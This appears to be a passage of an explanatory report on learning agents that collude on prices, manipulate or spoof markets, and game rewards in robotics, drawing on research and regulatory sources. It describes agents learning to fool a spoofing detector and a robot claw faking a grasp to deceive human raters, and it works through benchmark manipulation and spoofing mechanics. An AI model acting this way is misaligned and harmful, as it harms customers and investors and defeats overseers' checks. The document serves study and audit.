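| Both charge the competitive price, 1.47 | 47% | 0.2229 |
| Both charge the monopoly price, 1.92 | 36% | 0.3375 |
| One cuts to 1.66, the other stays at 1.92 | 62% and 22% | 0.4117 and 0.1999 |

At the monopoly price, each firm earns about 50 percent more than under competition, and the share of customers who buy nothing rises from 6 to 27 percent.

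The last row shows why high prices are hard to maintain. A firm that undercuts its rival gains 0.074 in that period. But if the rival responds by charging the competitive price for a while, and the first firm does the same, both earn 0.2229, and the firm that made the cut loses 0.115 in every period of the price war. One period of retaliation costs the firm more than it gained from the cut, as long as it values next period's profit nearly as much as today's. Two firms that understand this can keep prices high without discussing it, which economists call *tacit collusion*.

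Calvano and colleagues measure how far a pair of firms has got with the *profit gain*,

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N},$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per firm, $\pi^N$ the competitive profit and $\pi^M$ the monopoly profit. A profit gain of 80 percent means that each firm earns $0.2229 + 0.8 \times 0.1146$, or about 0.315.

### How two simple agents learned to keep prices high

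Each firm used an agent to set its price by *Q-learning*, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every action. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit the agent will earn, now and later, if it takes that action in that situation and chooses as well as it can afterwards. Here the situation was the pair of prices the two firms had charged in the previous period. The 15 permitted prices, from 1.43 to 1.97, gave 225 situations and 3,375 cells.

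After each period, the agent updates the one cell it has just used:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit the agent has just earned, $s'$ is the new situation, $\alpha$ is the speed of learning (0.15 in the main experiment) and $\delta$ is the weight on the future (0.95). Suppose a price cut has an estimated value of 6.00. The agent tries it and earns an excellent profit of 0.41, but the rival's response leaves it in a situation worth only 5.50. The new estimate is $0.85 \times 6.00 + 0.15 \times (0.41 + 0.95 \times 5.50)$, or about 5.95, which is slightly lower than before despite the immediate profit. An agent can learn to avoid price cuts this way without any concept of a rival, a cartel or a price war.

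The agents began by choosing prices at random and gradually relied more on their tables. In the main experiment, the chance of a random choice was 67 percent after 100,000 periods and about 2 percent after a million. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions, each lasting until neither agent's policy had changed for 100,000 periods. The average profit gain was 85 percent, which is a profit of about 0.320 per firm. When the researchers varied the speed of learning and the amount of exploration across 10,000 combinations, the average gain stayed between 70 and 90 percent.

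Prices rarely reached the monopoly level, but firms can earn most of the extra profit from monopoly pricing without charging the full monopoly price. Two firms that both charge 1.78, about two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, have a profit gain of 87 percent.

To find out why neither agent cut its price, the researchers forced one to do so for a single period, then let both follow their learned policies. In sessions where both agents had settled at 1.78, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54 in the next period, whatever the size of the cut. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases, and on average it reduced the discounted profit of the agent that made it by 3 to 4 percent.

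Two further tests suggested that the agents were not simply bad at finding the competitive price. Agents priced close to the competitive level when they had no memory of past prices, and so could not retaliate, or when they gave little weight to future profit. When next period's profit counted for 35 percent as much as today's, the profit gain fell to 16 percent. Some of that remaining gain arose because the 15 permitted prices did not include the exact competitive price.

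The profit gain fell with more competitors, to 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four. An extra firm that entered and left at random disrupted collusion more than any other change the researchers tried, but even then the gain was just under 60 percent.

### What the critics dispute

One objection is that the agents learn too slowly to matter. At a typical setting, they needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is 97 years for a firm that changes its prices every hour. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem but point out that prices start to rise long before the agents settle.

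In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used a more modern algorithm in the same market. It learns from batches of past experience and applies what it learns about one price to similar prices, instead of filling in each cell separately. Pairs of these agents could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, or just under six years of hourly changes. In 36 percent of the cases tested, retaliation made a one-period price cut unprofitable. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, since few firms would wait six years for a pricing system to learn.

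A firm could do some of the learning in a simulator before launch, but what an agent learns about one rival transfers poorly to another. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained agents with rivals they had not trained with, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 percent. The agents then learned to collude with their new rivals in less than a tenth of the original time.

A second objection is that the results depend on the choice of algorithm and its settings. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learning agents that explored enough did not collude. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested seven standard learning algorithms in a harsher market, where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings that did not involve an algorithm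 called UCB had reached competitive prices. But two UCB agents facing each other stayed near the highest permitted price, although each learned only from its own profit, without observing its rival's price. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

The most fundamental objection is that the apparent retaliation may not be what keeps prices high. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin attribute the high prices to poor exploration, because the agents never properly try the alternatives. Arnoud den Boer and colleagues showed that agents can respond to a price cut and then return to high prices without making the cut unprofitable. Ruling this out requires checking every possible way of departing from the high price, which den Boer's group could do only for a market with two permitted prices.

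Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, carried out that check for the full market with 15 prices. They trained 1,024 pairs of agents, froze their policies and first confirmed the original findings. Prices were high, rivals responded to a forced cut, and a one-period cut failed to pay in 92 percent of pairs. Then they looked further:

- They forced one agent to *raise* its price. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival responded by dropping its price, much as it did after a cut.
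- They calculated the best possible plan for each agent against its partner's frozen policy, including plans that kept undercutting. On average, the best plan earned 17.5 percent more than the agent was earning.
- They paired agents with a scripted rival that charged a high price but would switch to the competitive price for ever if undercut. Within four periods, 77 percent of the agents undercut it.
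- They paired agents from different training runs. The average price fell from 67 percent of the way between the competitive and monopoly prices to 13 percent.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the agents never try the plans that would beat their current ones, not because those plans would fail. Their evidence is stronger than the original test, which considered only simple price cuts. Their explanation is harder to reconcile with the finding that short-sighted agents compete, since poor exploration should affect those agents too. Most likely, the agents do use their memory of past prices to return to a high price, but high prices would not survive a determined and well-informed competitor.

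The distinction matters for the remedy, even though customers pay the same high price either way. If threats held prices up, an authority could look for the threats. If the high price depends on two particular agents having learned together, replacing or retraining one of them should bring prices down, at least until the new pair learns to coordinate.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Simulations cannot show whether any of this happens in real markets. The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had to infer which stations used it, because nobody had published a list. They looked for sudden, lasting changes in signs of automated pricing, such as how often a station changed its prices. Most of these changes happened around 2017, which suggests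 the method works.

Simply comparing stations with and without the software could be misleading, because a station might adopt it when its local market is already changing. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters to predict whether a station would adopt, since those decisions are less likely to reflect conditions in any one local market.

The effect on margins, the difference between the price of petrol and its cost to the station, depended on the competition:

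| Local market | Effect of adoption on margins |
|---|---|
| A station with no local competitor | No increase |
| Two stations, one adopts | No significant change |
| Two stations, both adopt | An increase |

Assad and colleagues had already found this pattern in their 2020 draft. According to Frick, average margins rise by almost a third when nearby competitors also adopt.

Margins rose only when both rivals adopted the software, which points to weaker competition. Stations without competitors did not gain, though they should have if the software had simply been better at judging what drivers would pay. The rise was also gradual, over a couple of years, which would fit agents that were learning.

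But the researchers inferred adoption from prices and could not see how the software worked. It may have learned to avoid price wars or followed a fixed rule, such as immediately matching every price cut, which would also discourage cuts. The study is good evidence that pricing software can raise prices in a real market, but much weaker evidence that it does so the way the simulated agents did.

### Language models as price-setters

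The objection about slow learning does not apply to language models, which are trained before they set their first price. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two agents built on GPT-4 into Calvano's market for 300 periods. Each agent could see the last 100 periods of prices, along with its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not mention collusion, retaliation or the nature of its competitor. The agents could not communicate.

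The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One repeated the instruction not to undermine profitability. The other included a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually means selling more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and near-monopoly profits. In some runs, prices exceeded the monopoly level. An owner could easily write either version without expecting it to affect competition.

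One possible reason is that agents with the first set of instructions wrote more often in their notes about avoiding price wars. To test whether such thoughts affected prices, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. Over 3,024 trials, prices rose by an average of 0.039, for a product that costs 1 to make. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount. These effects are small, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, so this can be only part of the explanation.

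Fish and colleagues found that their GPT-4 results also held for GPT-5.2, so the effect is not just a quirk of an older model. It is less clear whether it would hold in a messier market, and several studies from 2026 have examined what weakens it.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with DeepSeek-R1 that varied the sellers. "Patient" agents had instructions to maximise long-term profit.

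| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to data on past prices | 7% |
| One language-model agent and one Q-learning agent | 2% or 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

In the fourth row, the lower figure is for a Q-learning agent with a frozen policy and the higher is for an agent that kept learning. Differences in goals, information and type of algorithm weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. A market where shops use models of different sizes may therefore be less competitive than it looks.

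Bichler and colleagues found that how a firm connects a model to its market can matter as much as the model. In their winner-takes-all market, agents that received the raw history of rival prices and chose a new price every period kept prices high. Other agents received a summary of how profitable their own past prices had been, and every 25 periods they set the probability of choosing each price. When two of these agents competed, prices moved towards the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who examines only the prompt and the model will miss part of what determines the price.

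Agents can also collude by dividing up a market rather than charging similar prices for similar goods. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which firms run by language models did this, each specialising in different products, again without communicating.

Keppo and colleagues found that telling GPT-5-mini not to collude affected its behaviour, but this doesn't show that the instruction would work on every model. A model's own assurances are even weaker evidence that it won't collude. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it replied that it would not, though agents built on the same family of models had kept prices high in their experiments.

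### Software that pools rivals' data

In all of these experiments, each firm's agent acts separately and learns from what it can observe. By contrast, renters alleged that landlords coordinated their rents using software from RealPage, a Texas company, that recommends what to charge. The US Justice Department's case against RealPage focused on the sharing of information between competitors. Software of this kind could raise rents with a fixed formula, without learning anything, if competing landlords supplied their confidential data and followed the recommendations.

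Keppo and colleagues think their result on unequal data supports the theory behind the RealPage case. The support is indirect, because their experiment varied access to competitors' past prices, which sellers in many markets can already see. They did not test what happens when competitors give confidential records to a common supplier.

The renters' main case is now over. They began suing RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators in late 2022 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). According to a filing of 15 October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee has approved the settlements, which total $359,925,000 (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). The companies that settled deny wrongdoing but agreed to change their business practices. No court decided whether the software had fixed rents,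 so the case offers little guidance on when pricing software breaks the law.

Government cases continue. RealPage has settled with the Justice Department and argues that the deal also resolves claims by a group of states, but the states disagree (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). LivCor, a landlord owned by Blackstone, settled separately with nine states for $7 million (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*), and two other landlords settled with the District of Columbia for $9.3 million (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*).

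Two states have also passed laws on such software. New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only housing and prohibits landlords from setting rents with software that collects data from several owners and recommends prices to them. RealPage challenged it in court on free-speech grounds. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as one that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade. It also prohibits coercing someone to adopt the price the algorithm recommends.

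Both laws target shared software. Neither clearly covers two shops whose separate agents have each learned, from public prices alone, that cutting prices is unprofitable. This is the case that Calvano and colleagues studied, where customers are worse off although nobody has agreed to anything.

### What to check before and after switching an agent on

A firm that wants to avoid colluding cannot rely on good intentions, since none of the agents in these experiments had instructions to collude. It also cannot blame the software afterwards. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

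1. Ask the supplier what data the agent uses and who else uses it. If it draws on competitors' confidential data, or recommends prices to them too, the shop needs a lawyer before it needs any further tests.

2. Run the agent in a simulated market where the competitive price is known. Pair it with a copy of itself, with an unfamiliar agent and with a simple scripted rival. If the agent and its copy settled at 1.78 in Calvano's market, their profit gain would be 87 percent, and the shop should not use the agent in that form.

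3. Force the simulated rival to cut its price, then to raise it. A drop after a cut could be ordinary competition. A drop after both, followed by a return to the old high price, is the pattern that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found in their colluding pairs. The test cannot prove collusion, but it shows what to examine next.

4. Test the whole set-up that the shop will use, including the wording of the instructions, the price history the agent sees and how often it changes prices. Repeat the test after any change to these.

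5. Try the agent without its competitors' prices. If profits in the simulation barely change, the shop can leave them out for good. This is not a complete safeguard, as the two UCB agents showed.

Simulated rivals may behave differently from real ones, so the shop has to keep checking the agent after launch. It can keep its old pricing method for a random selection of products and compare margins. This shows how the agent affects prices, though rivals may respond to both groups of products. The shop should also record its costs and its competitors' prices, and note when a competitor appears to have automated. If margins rise after that and costs have not changed, the pattern matches the one at the German petrol stations. The comparison should run for at least two years, because margins there took about that long to rise, and a three-month trial could easily have missed the increase.

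Someone also has to review the prices and act on the results, and that person should have nothing to gain from high prices. A manager whose bonus depends on margins is therefore a poor choice. Most faults in an agent's objective eventually cost its owner money, which gives the owner a reason to look for them, but a fault that keeps prices high increases the owner's profits.

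## Agents that trade in financial markets

A trading agent's score depends on market prices, which its own orders move, although it cannot set them directly as a shop's pricing agent sets its own. It can therefore profit by predicting prices well or by pushing them in a direction that benefits its existing positions.

### A purchase that pays for itself

Suppose a trader holds 10,000 contracts, each of which pays out the closing price of one share. Just before the close, the trader's agent buys 500 shares, which lifts the price by $0.05. The agent pays at most $0.05 extra per share, so if the price then falls straight back, it loses at most about $25 plus fees. The contracts pay out $500 more (10,000 × $0.05), and whoever has to pay out on them loses that amount.

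If the agent's reward is the change in the value of the trader's account, it receives about $475 for the manipulation. It would receive the same reward for a good forecast that made $475, so the reward alone cannot be used to tell the two apart.

With $N$ contracts, $n$ purchased shares and a price rise of $\Delta$, the gain is at least

$$(N - n)\,\Delta,$$

which is positive whenever the contracts outnumber the shares, however small the price rise. If each further 500 shares lifted the price by another $0.05, the agent would do best on this formula by buying 5,000 shares, for a gain of at least $2,500. A system that searches harder for profit would manipulate the price more.

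The closing price in this example is a *benchmark*, a published price used to calculate payments on other contracts. The volume of contracts that depend on a benchmark is often much larger than the volume of trades that determine it (Zhang, 2019), and this difference makes manipulation profitable.

### Agents that discovered manipulation

In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) tested whether a program could discover market manipulation when its builder had given it no strategy. The simulated market had one stock and 900 ordinary traders, who based their orders on the stock's underlying value, its recent trend and chance. The program was a list of 800 actions, each either to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. An evolutionary algorithm worked on 10,000 of these lists for 1,500 generations and kept those that made the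 most money.

The winning list had the program buy heavily near the start, which pushed the price up. Trend-following traders then kept the price rising with little help from the program, which sold its shares at the higher prices. Mizuta also ran the search as a *backtest*, in which the program's orders had no effect on prices. The winning list in the backtest mostly had the program buy shares when they were priced below their underlying value, an ordinary investment strategy.

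Mizuta ran the full search only once, and acknowledges that the result shows that a program can discover manipulation but not how easily. The simulated traders were also easy to influence, since some of them gave far more weight to recent trends than to underlying value. Because every run used exactly the same traders, the program never learned a rule that would work in another market.

The contrast with the backtest is the more useful result, because firms usually evaluate trading programs on historical prices. Mizuta sees no need to worry about accidental manipulation while a program learns only from backtests. But this no longer holds if the agent keeps learning from live trades. A backtest also can't reveal manipulation that an agent has learned elsewhere, because its prices never respond to the agent's trades.

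Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, studied a market much like the one in the example. One trader had outside holdings that depended on a benchmark, and many background traders did not. The manipulator used either simple rules or a strategy that a neural network learned through deep reinforcement learning. It earned less on its trades in the market but gained significantly on its outside holdings. The traders' combined gains, including those on the manipulator's outside holdings, rose. The people on the other side of those holdings, who may not have traded in the market at all, paid for these gains.

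### Learning to spoof, and training it out

An *order book* is the list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. *Spoofing* means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone accepts them. Wang and Wellman, in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, say spoofers do this to mislead traders who watch the book. A spoofer who owns shares might place large bids just below the current price, wait for others to respond to the apparent demand by bidding more, then sell the shares and cancel the bids.

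Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, put an agent into a simulated stock market with 1,010 other traders. Ten of these were fast traders that predicted prices from the order book. Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand and used its orders to train a detector, a neural network that gives a trader's last 20 actions a score $\Theta$ between 0 and 1 for how much they resemble spoofing. Byrd then replaced the program with a Q-learning agent, which used the same simple method as Calvano's pricing agents. Its reward was its profit, minus a small fee for each request to the exchange. The agent could buy, sell, place bids just below the market price and cancel them, and it learned to spoof.

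Byrd tried two ways of preventing this. One reduced the reward $r$ for a profitable sale according to the detector's score:

$$r' = r\,(1 - \Theta).$$

A $1,000 profit with a score of 0.9 would count as $100. The other method did not change the reward, but made the agent less likely to choose an action that would make its recent history look like spoofing.

| Trader | Average detector score | Average profit per day | Average result for each fast trader, leaving out the fastest |
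|---|---|---|---|
| Honest program written by hand | 0.000 | $517 | −$1,654 |
| Agent that cannot place or cancel waiting bids | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Spoofing program written by hand | 0.842 | $48,627 | −$158,853 |
| Unrestricted agent | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Agent with reduced rewards | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Agent with adjusted choices | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

The unrestricted agent's spoofing cost the fast traders money, but the agent kept very little of it. Most of it went to slower traders, whom the fast ones had been exploiting. The owner's profit is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent disrupts a market.

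Byrd concludes that the last two agents made good profits without learning to spoof. Their low detector scores support this, but the last column gives reason to doubt it. These agents earned about 40 times as much as the honest program, and the fast traders lost about 50 times as much to them as they did in the honest program's market. Some of the extra profit may have come from legitimate use of waiting bids, which the honest program never placed. But the agents may also have gamed the detector by finding a form of spoofing it didn't recognise. Byrd acknowledges that this kind of guidance can only prevent behaviour that the detector recognises. The learning agent that could not place or cancel waiting bids certainly could not spoof in this way, and it earned the least.

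The behaviour described above all occurred in simulation. *Can Algorithms Learn to Manipulate the Order Book in Electronic Markets?* (Cartea, 2023) presented conditions that predict when a learning algorithm will start to spoof, applied them to Nasdaq data, and found that the market was conducive to spoofing. This is evidence that an algorithm could learn to spoof in a real market, but not that any has done so.

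### Two ways to collude without an agreement

Traders who have the same information can also profit by jointly limiting how much they trade. Suppose two traders learn that a share is worth $10 more than its current price. Every 100 shares they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price. If they compete, each buys 333 shares and earns about $1,110. If each buys only 250, the price rises less and each earns $1,250. But if one buys 375 while the other buys 250, the first earns $1,406 and the second earns $938, so each has an incentive to buy more.

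Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied this temptation in a simulated market with several informed Q-learning agents. Other traders bought and sold at random, and another group of investors responded to the price but not to news. The Q-learning agents couldn't communicate or see one another's orders. They knew only the current asset's value and the previous asset's value and price. Across a wide range of conditions, they learned, in two different ways, to trade less aggressively, and they earned more than they would have under competition.

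The first relies on a threat triggered by price moves. If the last price responded only moderately to news, the agents traded cautiously, because they had learned that this was most profitable in that situation. They did so without inferring anything about their rivals. After a large response, they all competed aggressively, which lowered everyone's profits for a while. An agent that bought too much was likely to trigger this competition. The threat worked only when the price gave a fairly clear sign of how the informed agents had traded, which meant that there had to be little random trading and a large group of investors who ignored news.

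When random trading made the price harder to read, the threat stopped working, but the agents still traded cautiously because they shared a learning bias. Suppose an aggressive trade is equally likely to earn $60 or lose $40, while a cautious one always earns $8. The aggressive trade earns more on average ($10), but an agent that loses $40 on its first attempt may stop trying it. An agent that earns $60 will repeat the trade, and its estimate of the trade's value will fall towards $10 as it gains experience. The agents therefore tend to correct estimates that are too high, but not those that are too low. When this makes all of them too cautious, they all profit.

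Researchers disagree about whether threats or poor exploration keep prices high among pricing agents. Dou and colleagues found both mechanisms in trading agents, each under different market conditions. This makes it harder to choose a remedy, because reducing random trading weakens collusion that depends on the learning bias but strengthens collusion that depends on threats. Increasing the number of informed traders weakens both. Both kinds of collusion make it harder for other investors to trade without moving the price, and make prices reflect news less accurately.

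Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, so there can be none without agreement or intent. This is a reasonable objection to the word, and Dou and colleagues accept that the learning bias might not count as collusion under the stricter definition used by Calvano's group. But other investors face the same worse prices whatever economists call the behaviour. The greater uncertainty is whether trading firms' much more complicated systems would learn the same behaviour.

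Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes newer research by Dou and Goldstein in which informed AI traders could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy because prices are rising. Mizuta's program exploited the same kind of investor on its own.

### What regulators fear

In April 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* raised the possibility that trading models could learn that they profit more during market stress, and then act to make stress more likely. For example, a fund with spare cash can buy cheaply when others have to sell in a hurry, so an agent trading for it could raise its reward by selling enough to trigger such sales. The Bank also warned that collusion or other manipulation might emerge without the human manager intending it or knowing about it.

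These scenarios were hypothetical. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no current risk to the whole financial system from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

The Bank has since paid more attention to the subject, and by April 2026 it was running simulations of AI risks, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). The tests were to focus on herding, in which many agents sell at once and worsen a fall in prices (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In June, deputy governor Sarah Breeden compared AI models to teenagers who lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching. now Finance's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026)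 adds that the Bank was studying herding with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Their work includes possible market-wide switches to limit or stop trading.

*Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Hall was more specific in November about agents working together and listed collusion among the dangers. The Financial Policy Committee's assessment that month examined what might happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information or to one another (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, scheduled a public forum on autonomous trading agents for 28 October (EconoTimes, *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct.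 28 Forum*, 2026).

Herding and manipulation need different remedies. In a herd, every agent may be doing what its owner wants, such as selling before losses grow, and the harm comes from all of them doing it together, so correcting one agent's reward would achieve little. An agent that moves a benchmark to increase its own payout causes harm on its own, and its owner can take steps to stop it.

### No documented real case

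As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented real case of a trading agent that learned to manipulate a market. The OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), an entry in its AI incidents monitor, describes the harm as plausible, not as something that has happened. People have spoofed markets, and Byrd notes that the CFTC filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020 alone, including a record settlement of $920 million. But those cases are not evidence that a program discovered spoofing through learning.

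In 2012 the American firm Knight Capital lost hundreds of millions of dollars when faulty software sent a flood of unwanted orders. Ordinary software faults like this one are not examples of specification gaming or misgeneralised objectives, because the software was not pursuing a reward.

One reason for the lack of cases may be that few firms let agents trade freely. Human traders interviewed for St. Clair's *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (2026) did not expect AI agents to replace them soon. Learning systems already have narrower roles, though. Dou and colleagues mention that American regulators have approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning.

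Learned manipulation would also be hard for outsiders to detect. Public market data is anonymous, so researchers cannot link a cancelled bid to a sale by the same trader. A regulator could make that link, but would still need the firm's training records to tell whether the agent had learned the tactic or a programmer had written it. The lack of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that learned manipulation has never happened.

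### What existing controls would catch

American and European rules require controls on automated trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange and block those that exceed credit limits or look like errors. FINRA, the industry body that supervises American brokers, has issued guidance on testing trading algorithms. In the EU, rules under MiFID II, the main law on financial markets, require firms to test algorithms before release, be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once, and monitor their own trading for signs of manipulation.

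| Control | What it would catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on each order's size and price | Mistaken or runaway orders | The purchase of 500 shares, or a series of bids that each look normal |
| Kill switch that cancels a firm's orders | Further harm, once someone notices a problem | Manipulation that looks like steady profit |
| Testing before release | Manipulation, if simulated prices respond to the agent's orders | Manipulation, if the test uses fixed historical prices |
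| Monitoring for manipulation | Known patterns, such as large bids that a trader cancels after selling | New patterns, and collusion between agents at different firms |
| Halt to trading across a market | A sudden crash, including one caused by herding | A benchmark that is wrong by five cents |

Limits and kill switches mainly protect against agents that fail in obvious ways. Benchmark manipulation is harder to stop because each order is normal and the firm's accounts look healthy. More human approval would help in principle, but Breeden says that relying on a person to check every action an agent takes is "unlikely to be realistic" (FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*).

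### Manipulation without intent

Even if an investigator finds the pattern, it may not be an offence. US derivatives law defines spoofing as placing an order with the intention of cancelling it before anyone accepts it. Byrd notes that, under the CFTC's guidance, even reckless trading does not count as spoofing, so an agent's accidental spoofing might not be a violation. Mizuta cites a similar argument by the legal scholar Gregory Scopino that nobody may be liable when an AI trader manipulates a market and its builder did not intend it to.

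Intent matters more in some rules than in others. The same US law also prohibits reckless disregard for orderly trading at the close, which might cover an agent that repeatedly pushed up closing prices in a futures market. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers orders that are likely to give false signals about supply, demand or price, whatever the trader intended, but it exempts trades made for legitimate reasons and in line with accepted market practice.

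Removing intent from the law altogether would create another problem, because a rule based only on the pattern of trades would punish some honest traders whose trades look like manipulation. Cornerstone Research's *A Contextual Approach to Benchmark Manipulation Claims* gives the examples of traders who reduce their risk near the close and funds that adjust their holdings to match an index. *Banging the close* (Saakvitne, 2016) shows in a model that heavy trading around a benchmark can simply be the best way to carry out an order.

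Regulators could instead judge what the firm did to prevent manipulation. Mizuta suggests requiring builders to stop their programs from manipulating markets, and Byrd suggests that regulators recommend or require several detectors for unwanted behaviour. According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall warned in 2024 that heads of trading would be held responsible if their agents went wrong. This approach avoids deciding what an agent intended, but it works only if firms can reliably test their agents.

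For the benchmark example, a firm could run the agent twice in a simulated market where prices respond to its orders, once with the 10,000 contracts and once without them, keeping all other conditions the same, including the news about the share. If the agent buys 500 shares before the close only when it holds the contracts, a forecast cannot explain the purchase. The test must exclude any earlier sale of shares to reduce the risk on the contracts, because buying those shares back at the close would be a legitimate reason for the trade. In a third run, the firm could give the agent contracts that pay more when the price falls. If the agent now sells before the close, the firm has good evidence that it is trading to move the benchmark, and would struggle to claim later that it had not known.

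## Robots, vehicles and building controls

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects, using people's judgements of short videos as the reward. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it, which was easier to learn than grasping.

An agent that controls a real machine can injure people or wreck equipment if it games its reward. Researchers have often seen such gaming in simulation, but evidence from real machines is limited.

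### The claw and the camera

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, designed the training method for tasks that people can recognise but can't easily write a reward for. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network learns to predict these choices by assigning a reward to each moment, and the agent trains to maximise that predicted reward. If the predicted rewards over the two clips add up to $R_1$ and $R_2$, the chance that the person picks the first is

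$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}.$$

Suppose people prefer a real grasp to a miss nine times out of ten. To match those preferences, the network has to give the grasp about 2.2 more reward than the miss, since $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. If people can't tell a fake grasp from a real one, the fake also earns about 2.2 more than a miss, so the reward gives the agent no incentive to learn real grasping, which is harder.

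Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new judgements throughout training stopped agents from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. This would not have corrected the claw's behaviour, because people who saw the same misleading view would have made the same mistake again. Dharna and colleagues trace the problem to the single camera angle. According to OpenAI's *learning from human preferences*, the researchers fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. They did not need to add a penalty for faking.

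### Which exploits survive the move to a real machine

Robots often learn in simulators, where they can fall over thousands of times without breaking anything. An exploit that relies on an error in the simulated physics usually stops working on a real machine. Dharna and colleagues describe a game of hide-and-seek in which simulated agents "surfed" on top of boxes because the software let them push themselves along without touching the ground, which no real robot could do.

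*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) warns that transferring a policy to a real robot can endanger the robot and anyone near it if the policy relies on an exploit that works only in simulation. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) gives an example with only five states. The shortest route to the goal passes through a state from which the real machine cannot recover, so the best policy in simulation fails completely in reality.

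Some simulators are neural networks trained on recordings of a robot. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined several for the four-legged ANYmal D. The 10,000 rows of recorded data included no falls. Policies trained in some of these simulators fell in at most one of 512 episodes generated by the network, but in all 80 episodes governed by physics. They had moved into conditions far from those in the recordings, where the simulator wrongly predicted that the robot would stay upright. A developer can check for this by measuring how far a policy strays from the data and making sure the data includes failures.

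Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-GRPO*, followed one exploit from a simulator to a real robot arm. The instruction was to lift a can and place it beside a pot, but the simulator checked only whether the can ended up beside the pot. Some policies learned to shove the pot towards the can, which worked partly because a hard knock moved the simulated pot unrealistically far. With the real arm, the same knock moved the pot much less, and many shoves failed that had counted as successes in simulation.

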